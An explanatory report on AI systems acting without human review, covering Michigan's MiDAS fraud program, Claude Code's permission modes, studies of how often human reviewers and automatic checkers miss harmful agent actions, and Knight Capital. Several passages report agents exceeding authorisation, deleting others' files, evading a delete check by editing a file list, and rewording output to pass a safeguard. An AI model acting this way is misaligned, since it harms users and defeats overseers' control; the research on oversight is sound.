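# AI systems that act without human review: catching, correcting and accounting for harm

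## What a human reviewer does, and what is lost without one

Automated decision-making means letting software make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether a benefit claim is fraudulent or whether a shop owes a customer a refund. Some of this software follows rules written by a programmer. A newer kind, the agent, is an AI system with tools that let it run code, send messages or move money. Whoever runs such a system has to decide how much a human reviewer should check its decisions, either before or after they take effect. Removing the reviewer saves time and wages, but it is harder to describe what is lost, because a reviewer does several jobs.

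### One fraud case, followed twice

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. A claimant and her former employer might report different figures for her last wages.

When there is a human reviewer, someone is responsible for resolving the mismatch. The agency had a team that "investigated and adjudicated overpayments and fraud", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A member of that team could call the employer, learn that the two figures covered different weeks, and close the case, or she could conclude that the claimant had lied. If so, the file would include her name, her reasons and the date, and the claimant would know whom to argue with.

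Without a reviewer, MiDAS made the same comparison, flagged the mismatch and sent out a questionnaire, often to a mailbox that nobody was checking. An unreturned questionnaire led to a fraud finding, as did certain multiple-choice answers, according to the Sixth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Michigan Public (2015) reported, while the system was still running, that a finding carried a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. When the State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement, it said the lawsuit alleged wrongful seizure of paychecks and tax refunds without due process.

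Michigan's automated unemployment fraud program wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). A later audit found that 93% of the automatic findings were wrong, and that 44% were wrong even when a reviewer had taken part. The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state now uses an AI tool to pick out food-aid cases for scrutiny and is adding a document scanner whose output staff can verify afterwards, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

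### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in a system's decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or watching its individual decisions.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out the same three positions for robotic weapons, but added that a weapon with a human supervisor is still effectively out of the loop if the supervision is too limited. One of its examples is a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and gives its operator about half a second to overrule it.

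Definitions of a human "in the loop" vary, which matters to anyone reading a vendor's assurance that there is one. In research on automated driving, Merat (2019) defines the term by whether the driver has physical control and how closely the driver monitors the situation. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats these arrangements, counts anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including supervisors whom others would place "on" it and people who merely rubber-stamp decisions.

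The person's position also does not show how much they can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a route planner. The planner could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout on choices such as departure time and number of stops. The driver approves the route in all three cases, but in the first the driver can only reject a route that the planner would have computed for anyone.

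Changing a setting can move the same product between positions. Human Rights Watch described a South Korean sentry robot that could not fire without a human command but also had an automatic mode. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, also has several modes. Anthropic, which makes it, documents a Manual mode that keeps a human in the loop by asking before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. The user is on the loop while watching the screen and out of it after walking away. In bypass mode, with a few exceptions, the software approves every tool call (one action an agent takes through a tool) that reaches the permission check, without asking anyone.

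Most interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, and users can switch to it from Manual mid-session by pressing Shift+Tab a few times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* argues that manual review can become a habit, since users approve 97% of the requests put to them. Someone assessing a deployment can't tell from the product's name whether a person approved a particular command, because that depends on which mode the session was in at the time.

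### Catch, correction and trail

The Michigan reviewer did three separable things. She could catch an error by noticing that a decision was harmful, before or after it took effect. She could correct it, which in full means stopping the harmful process, undoing its effects and removing the fault that caused it. She also left an accountability trail, which is evidence good enough to establish what was done, in what context, under what rule and authority, and who answers for it. Much of this trail is a by-product of human review, because approving a case attaches a named person, a reason and a time to it.

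Official accounts of oversight do not always include all three. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines oversight as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. This covers catching harm and the power to correct it, but not keeping a record. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, recommends human control points during a task, approval for decision-making steps, and auditing and reversibility after the task is over.

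An organisation can lose any one of these functions and keep the other two.

When a human reviewer stops checking a system's output, the first thing lost is the ability to catch errors. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. An officer who adopts a score simply because the tool produced it is still accountable for the decision and can still decide otherwise, but nobody has checked the score. The EDPS regards such a decision as equivalent to an automated one.

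People can scrutinise a system without having the power to correct it. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise English school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so its members could not themselves fix any problems they noticed.

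Michigan is also an example of a lost trail. The agency learned that its findings were wrong, ended the practice and eventually paid people back. Yet after a state Supreme Court ruling in April 2019, more than three years after the shutdown, the political news service Gongwer observed that the state "has never really said what went wrong". The program might have malfunctioned, or it might have worked as designed while people set the wrong thresholds for fraud. The agency had declined to comment because of the lawsuits, so its files may well have held the answer. Withholding a record is a different failure from never making one, but a claimant in 2019 could not have told which had happened.

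### The other jobs of the human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a policymaker might have for putting a human in the loop, and several have nothing to do with accuracy. Showing that a system makes fewer mistakes than a person, the usual argument for removing reviewers, is therefore not enough to justify removing them. Most of the nine reasons fit fairly easily under catch, correction or trail, although Crootof and colleagues do not sort them that way.

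| Role | What the person is there to do | Function served |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong results, adapt a general rule to an unusual case, counter bias | Catch and correction |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Correction |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | Trail |
| Dignitary | Show respect by having a human decide about a human | None of the three |
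| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Trail |
| Stand-in | Demonstrate that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | None of the three |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Correction, by buying time |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | None of the three |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | None of the three |

A human reviewer can correct more than factual errors. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The program is right about the population it was built on, so a benchmark of its average accuracy might never reveal the problem, but a doctor who knows the patient would see it at once.

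A more accurate system therefore addresses only the first row of the table and perhaps part of the second. It does not give a refused claimant reasons or make anyone answerable for the refusal. Some of the remaining roles are weak grounds for keeping a reviewer. A reviewer who is there only to reassure the public protects no one, and preserving jobs is a labour policy that needs separate justification.

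The accountability role can also go badly wrong. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an outcome they had no real power over. US road-safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before a crash, so a human was formally driving at the moment of impact. A record of who was in control would be accurate but would mislead an investigator unless it also showed when control changed hands. Giving the person a larger part in the decision is not a simple fix. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more often human and machine hand work back and forth, the easier the result is to explain but the harder it is to assign responsibility for it.

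### A log is not yet a trail

An AI system that acts without human review usually leaves a log, the raw list of events it records. A log becomes an accountability trail only if someone can use it to answer the questions people ask after a harm.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. If the log shows that the agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the data it returned, nobody can reconstruct the action.

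Or suppose the log accurately records the query and the email in full, but leaves out an earlier attempt. The agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the text, and a person approved the second version. An investigator who sees only the second email cannot tell whether the agent reworded it to get past a safeguard.

Accurate log entries can even point to the wrong party. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who compromises a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because it attributes each action to the trusted agent, which delays discovery.

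AI agents can give a fluent account of what they did, but the account may be wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance (2026)*, a survey of AI trading agents, treats it as a claim to test against other records. People's explanations need testing too, because they may be after-the-fact rationalisations. But a human reviewer can be questioned by someone with the power to compel an answer, and can lose their job for giving a false one.

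### Ten thousand refunds a day

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that settles 10,000 refund claims a day and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. It pays some customers refunds they are not owed and wrongly refuses others. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each claim, the work would take 500 hours a day, or more than sixty people on eight-hour shifts, so the shop has an obvious reason to let the agent act alone.

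Nothing distinguishes the 100 from the other 9,900. Two versions of the agent, both without a reviewer, could be equally accurate but keep different records. The first logs a claim number, an amount and a time. The second also keeps the evidence the agent relied on, the refund policy in force at the time, and the name of the manager who authorised the agent to pay. If the policy requires proof of purchase for refunds above $200, nobody can tell from the first log whether a $300 refund broke the rule, because the log has no field for the proof. Nian and colleagues prove that when records lack a field that a rule depends on, compliance with that rule is undecidable from those records, however many events the system logs.

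Some authorities already list accountability gaps as a separate risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance lists accountability as one of five classes of risk, along with privilege, design, behaviour and structure. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency that co-wrote the guidance, listed "accountability gaps" alongside privilege escalation when announcing it. Listing the gap separately does not show that it is a separate risk, because it might be just one more consequence of letting the system act alone.

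This comparison tests whether a missing trail is a risk distinct from autonomy. Both refund agents act without a reviewer, and each makes 100 mistakes a day. If the first is still more dangerous to run, the lack of a reviewer cannot be the whole explanation.

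## Detecting harmful decisions with and without a reviewer

Without a reviewer, the refund shop loses a lot in error detection if she would have noticed ninety of the agent's 100 daily mistakes, but very little if she would have noticed only five. Most of the evidence on how many mistakes reviewers notice comes from coding agents, so it applies only roughly to a refund desk.

### How much checking there is to lose

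Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its developer interface, and had its own model, Claude, classify them (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). About 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

A human who was "involved in some way" did not necessarily approve the action. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said a call had no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, since a customer may have someone review the agent's work later in a system Anthropic can't see. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on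 the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code. New users let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

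That may be right, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a harmful decision. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. Anthropic also concedes that experienced users may be setting harder tasks, which need more input.

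These measurements date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Most sessions now start in auto mode, so a new user may never see a per-action prompt unless she looks for one.

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, by Anthropic's August 2026 count, so they evidently can push back. A plan describes what is going to happen, whereas a permission prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to the damage in 31 of the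 reports. In 80, the user had switched prompts off altogether.

### One dangerous command per tester

Measuring a reviewer's miss rate requires planting a harmful action and seeing whether the reviewer stops it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode's automatic checker on the same commands.

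The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the checker blocked 937, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked 6 that the checker allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

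If either the human or the checker could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). The checker alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person who answers every prompt raises the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points.

If people and the checker failed independently, we would expect testers with a 13.6% catch rate to have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the checker let through, but they stopped only 6. Whatever made those commands hard for the checker to catch seems to have made them hard for people too.

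The testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Some of those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been clicking through prompts quickly from the start.

Anthropic then had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of damage to a production system, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the groups may have differed in skill, type of work, or how often the safety systems flagged them. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure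 the risk in an ordinary session.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to justify changing its default, which is one reason to discount the experiment. Another is that the testers had no code of their own at stake, and a developer might well read a command aimed at her own database more carefully. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, which would make 13.6% too generous. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his weblog the next day that the checker beats constant approval requests, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

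*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a very different number. Its 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

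Any of three differences between the studies could account for much of the gap between the 86% and 40% miss rates. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, met a bad action every two or three prompts instead of once in a session, and finished in about eleven minutes. The kind of action also mattered. Participants in the approve-everything group blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling 79% of the time, but blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight only 12% of the time. Many who allowed the call probably noticed it and thought it helpful, rather than missing it.

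In another of Yan's groups, participants saw fewer prompts because a model screened the actions first. The model caught all 7 overreach actions in this small set and referred them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. This kind of screening stops a harmful action only if the person rejects it.

A reviewer's miss rate seems to depend heavily on how often she sees something bad and on what the screen shows her about it, so neither 86% nor 40% belongs in a risk assessment for a refund desk. The shop could measure its own rate as the vendor did, by planting false claims.

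### What automatic checkers miss

The checker's 89% also depends on the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 17% miss rate (about nine misses) on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way. These cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the checker's miss rate on harms that nobody noticed is unknown.

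In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the checker treats this as permission for the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code, which the user didn't ask for.

A checker's miss rate depends partly on how many ordinary actions its developer is willing to block by mistake. Auto mode's checker first runs a quick yes-or-no filter, then reasons at more length about whatever the filter flags. On its own, the filter missed 6.6% of the harmful actions and would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, or 850 in Anthropic's test set of 10,000. Adding the reasoning step cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%, or 40, but raised the miss rate to 17%. Buyers need both numbers to judge a checker, since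 a vendor can improve either at the expense of the other.

Independent tests have concentrated on vague instructions, and the results are much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similarly named jobs belonged to other people. The agent took 142 actions that touched something off limits, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through. Some of these got through because auto mode allows file edits inside the project folder without consulting the checker, on the reasoning that people can review such edits later. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them, and this edit wasn't checked. Such unchecked edits made up 36.8% of all actions that changed anything. The checker still missed 70% of the harmful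 actions that did reach it.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work. A deployment's figure falls between the two, depending on how often its instructions leave the limits unstated.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same jobs on three products. The products' permission checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. They blocked permitted actions at rates that didn't differ significantly from those for out-of-scope actions, so there was little sign that they could tell the two apart.

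The main explanation was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that she meant only her own. The agent therefore proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Yang and colleagues then added to each request a statement of the permitted environment, owner and component, and resubmitted the same actions.

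| Test | Harmful actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague instructions | 142 | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | 84 | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues, all three with the rule stated | 143 | 8% to 26%, depending on the product |

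False blocks fell too. Using a stronger model instead did not have this effect. Misses did not fall in two of the products, and in Claude Code they fell only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. When the agents repeated the whole jobs with the rule in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

This safety measure seems to need fewer resources than any other in the literature on checkers, but the researchers took their statements from the answer key. At a real company, someone has to know the right rule and write it down. The behavior of Yan's participants suggests that people avoid doing so. One group could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and 114 of the 140 rules they chose were "ask". When the assistant asked about an action that overreached, they approved it two times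 out of three.

Neither Ji's test nor Yang's had human reviewers judge the same actions. A user knows which files are hers, which the checker did not, so a user who read the prompt properly might have done far better. Anthropic similarly concedes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. However, it is difficult to keep human reviewers careful.

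### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

Once a machine does the work, the person supervising it gets worse at noticing that it has failed and at taking over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and factories and airlines encountered it decades before anyone built an AI agent. The name is slightly confusing, because the problem can be severe even for someone who is formally in the loop and whose approval the system requires.

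Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account, is mainly about industrial process plants. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore install automatic alarms, and Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm isn't working. A company has the same problem if it replaces its reviewer with an automated checker and then asks someone to monitor the checker.

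One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, after many approvals, a person reviewing an AI system's decisions can probably click "approve" without noticing what the decision is.

Besides being inattentive, a supervisor who steps in because of an alarm lacks the picture that an operator running a plant by hand has of what the process is doing and where it is heading. That picture takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process. The supervisor's skills have also faded through disuse, and she needs them in an emergency, when the work is harder than usual. If the company installed the computer because it decides better than people do, she also has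 to judge decisions that, by assumption, she could not have made as well herself.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested part of this with a navigation task and an expert system, an older kind of program that gives advice from stored rules. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed the poorer understanding mainly to a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and found that how much control the person kept made a major difference. This gives some support to designs in which the reviewer does part of the work before seeing the machine's answer.

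Failing to monitor an automated system can be fatal. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes, and they could not recover the aircraft when the autopilot disconnected.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make the problems with human review worse. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, while its user is also trying to get her own work done. Overloaded users take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. This is a position paper that draws mostly on other people's research, but newer experiments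 suggest the same. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered work with a silent defect. Participants who missed it were often highly confident. Some had run generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some had found evidence of it but misread it.

A wrong result that looks plausible is harder to catch than a crash, and it seems to be the more common problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of real incidents, counts 152 undetected failures. In 114 of them, the error was in a finished output that looked correct. In the other 38, the agent carried the error into later steps.

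A reviewer who catches few errors is still worth having if nothing else would catch them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a scientist working with a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. Over three experiments the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors, low rates like the testers' 13.6%. But the human often picked out results that made no scientific sense, usually by looking at plots, while the agents tended to diagnose faults through code and logs. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the checker also blocked 137 of the 143 cases the testers caught. Before removing a reviewer, it would be worth knowing how many of the errors she catches would otherwise be missed, which can't be worked out from her overall catch rate.

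Referring fewer actions to the reviewer may also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a checker that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and treats the person's attention as a limited resource to use where it does most good. Its results come from modelling rather than from observing real reviewers, which is a weakness of the field generally. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that work on what overseers do in real settings is only beginning.

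### Finding harm afterwards

Once a harmful decision gets past the reviewer and the checker, it takes effect, and the shop can only catch it afterwards. Catching it late still helps a lot when someone can reverse the action, as with most refunds, and it also limits how many more people the same fault harms. The three usual ways to catch these decisions are checking a random sample, watching the totals, and listening to complaints.

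One way to detect harmful decisions is to check a random sample. If an agent settles 10,000 claims a day and gets 100 wrong, an auditor who checks a random 1% looks at 100 claims a day, which takes five hours at three minutes each. On average she finds one of the 100 errors, and on more than a third of days she finds none.

This works well for measuring the agent's overall error rate. After 30 days she has checked 3,000 claims and found about 30 errors, so the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%. If the rate doubled, she would know within weeks.

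Sampling is much worse at finding a particular fault. Suppose the agent mishandles one unusual kind of claim, and this wrongly refuses one customer a day. Each such refusal has a 1% chance of landing in the sample, so the fault goes unseen for 100 days on average, and by then it has harmed about 100 people. The average also hides a long tail, because there is a 37% chance that the auditor still hasn't seen a case after 100 days. For faults as rare as this, the rule is roughly:

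average wait in days = 1 ÷ (harmful decisions per day × share sampled × chance that the auditor recognises one)

The last term is easy to forget. Like any reviewer, the auditor can miss errors, because 99 of every 100 claims she checks are fine and people stop noticing errors when nearly everything they check is fine. If she recognises half of the errors she sees, the wait becomes 200 days. A single wrong refusal also looks like one of the agent's ordinary mistakes. If she needs three cases to suspect a pattern, the wait is 300 days even if she recognises every error.

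The shop can shorten the wait by checking more claims. A 10% sample brings the average down to ten days, but it means checking 1,000 claims a day, which takes 50 hours of work, or more than six full-time people. Targeting the sample takes less work, but the auditor must first suspect which claims are affected. If the fault affects only claims for second-hand goods, and there are 200 of those a day, checking 50 of them gives a one-in-four chance of finding it each day, for an average wait of four days.

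Outcome monitoring means watching totals, such as the number of refunds paid, for unexpected changes, without anyone reading individual claims. If the agent normally approves 6,000 of the 10,000 daily claims, chance alone moves that number by about 50 on a typical day, and sales, holidays and faulty batches will move it more. When a bad update wrongly refuses 500 people, the drop is visible the same afternoon. Monitoring never detects the fault that refuses one person a day, because 365 refusals a year are well within the random variation in the annual total.

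Totals can also hide large faults that cancel each other out. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control. An agent told to stay within a daily refund budget could similarly offset wrongful payments to one group by wrongly refusing refunds to another.

Complaints from the people affected can reveal a fault quickly. If one in twenty wrongly refused customers complains, the one-a-day fault produces a complaint every 20 days on average, five times as fast as the 1% sample. But customers who received money they weren't owed don't complain, and others don't know that a decision was made about them, assume the refusal is correct, or give up. Someone also has to treat a complaint as possible evidence of a fault, rather than as one more unhappy customer. Michigan's fraud program ran for about two years even though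 many people had reason to object.

Sometimes the person who notices errors has no connection to the AI system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an incident in which a firm published work produced with an AI tool chain, and an academic outside the firm then found errors in it.

Organisations could also spot shared faults sooner by pooling what they find. Htin proposes that companies report major AI failures and near misses to a central database, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. Suppose 100 shops run the same agent, a fault makes it wrongly refuse one claim a day at each shop, and each shop checks 1% of its claims. Together they would find an average of one case a day. A shop working alone would see one odd refusal every few months and dismiss it.

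### Harms that none of these methods reveals

Some harms don't show in the decision. An agent settling a refund might read a customer's private messages unnecessarily. The refund is correct, so the auditor passes it, the totals don't change, and the customer never finds out. Yan counted this as overreach, and about a third of the people who had to review every action let the assistant read private messages when it asked. Without an approval prompt, people don't get the chance to object.

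Some harms are visible only across many decisions. Suppose an AI agent handling a shop's refunds asks for proof of purchase somewhat more often when a customer's name looks foreign. Each request is defensible under the refund policy, so checking a sample of claims one by one would reveal no errors. Customers can't see how the shop treated others. Comparing groups of customers could expose the pattern, but someone would have to think of making that comparison and have the data for it.

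An auditor can also make the same mistake as the agent. If a forged receipt fooled the agent, the same receipt will probably fool her, and if the written policy is wrong, she will mark the agent correct for following it. Checking more claims makes her more confident without correcting these mistakes.

Finally, an auditor can sample only from what the system recorded, so even checking every entry would not reveal an action missing from the list. In Ji's test, the agent deleted things by editing a file, so someone reviewing a list of delete commands would have found nothing wrong.

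## Stopping an autonomous system and undoing its mistakes

Catching a harmful decision helps the person it harmed only once somebody corrects it. Correction takes four steps: stopping the system, reversing the decision's effects, compensating people for any harm that remains, and fixing the fault.

Suppose a bad update makes the refund agent refuse every claim. The shop halts the harm by suspending the agent, and reverses it by paying the valid claims the agent refused. If a customer's bank charged her an overdraft fee while she waited, the shop compensates her for the fee. Someone then has to repair the update and test the repair, or the shop will have to halt the agent again soon after restarting it.

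### 417 wrong decisions an hour

The number of harmful decisions a faulty system makes before it stops is roughly:

harm before the halt = harmful decisions per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

The refund agent settles 10,000 claims a day, or about 417 an hour. If a fault makes every decision wrong, and the shop takes six hours to notice and one more to stop the agent, the agent gets about 2,900 claims wrong, compared with about 29 at its usual 1% error rate.

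Operators can use the formula to decide what to improve. Here, halving the time to notice would spare about 1,250 customers, while an instant off switch would spare 417. If the fault instead wrongly refuses one customer a day and goes unnoticed for 100 days, an instant off switch makes practically no difference.

The number can get so large because a fault in the system repeats across every case it touches. A human reviewer who spends three minutes on each claim settles 160 in an eight-hour day. If she misreads the refund policy, she spoils at most 160 claims that day, and a colleague may well correct her. An agent that misreads the policy does so on all 10,000 claims, and running several copies of it doesn't help, because they share a model and a set of instructions. People can also fail together if they all work from the same faulty manual. An advantage of a shared fault is that a single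 repair fixes it for all future claims. If the shop recorded which version of the agent settled each claim, it can also search for everyone affected.

The formula counts decisions without measuring the damage from each, so it treats a wrong $20 refund the same as a wrong $2,000 one. It also assumes that the rate of harm stays constant while people respond, but their response sometimes increases it.

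### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its software quickly enough. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The software was a conventional program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server, which still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that used to turn on the old function. That function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested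 the function.

When trading began, the eighth server started sending orders without limit. In about 45 minutes, it and other servers turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for every minute the fault ran.

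Senior staff at Knight noticed when the market opened that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so the person watching had to remember it. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

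Knight's technicians were trying to remove the fault before they had halted the system. If staff must diagnose a fault before they are allowed to switch anything off, the system keeps running while they do so. An automatic limit avoids this delay. Knight already had such limits in one trading group, where certain strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

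Knight had also missed a chance to prevent the losses. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order program and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's trading also moved share prices, so some other investors paid more or received less than they would have, while others gained. It would be hard to identify all of these investors, let alone restore their positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

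Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices. The firm changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The refund shop could set its own automatic limit of 300 approvals an hour. Its agent normally approves about 250 claims an hour, and chance alone would almost never push that above 300. If a fault made the agent approve every claim, the cap would stop it after about 43 minutes, when it had wrongly paid about 120 claims. Without the cap, it would wrongly pay nearly 1,200 over the seven hours. The cap would not stop a fault that makes the agent refuse every claim, so the shop also needs an alarm for unusually few approvals. On a busy sale day, the cap may stop an agent that is working properly, and claims will then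 pile up unless the shop has kept staff who can settle them.

### Sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them

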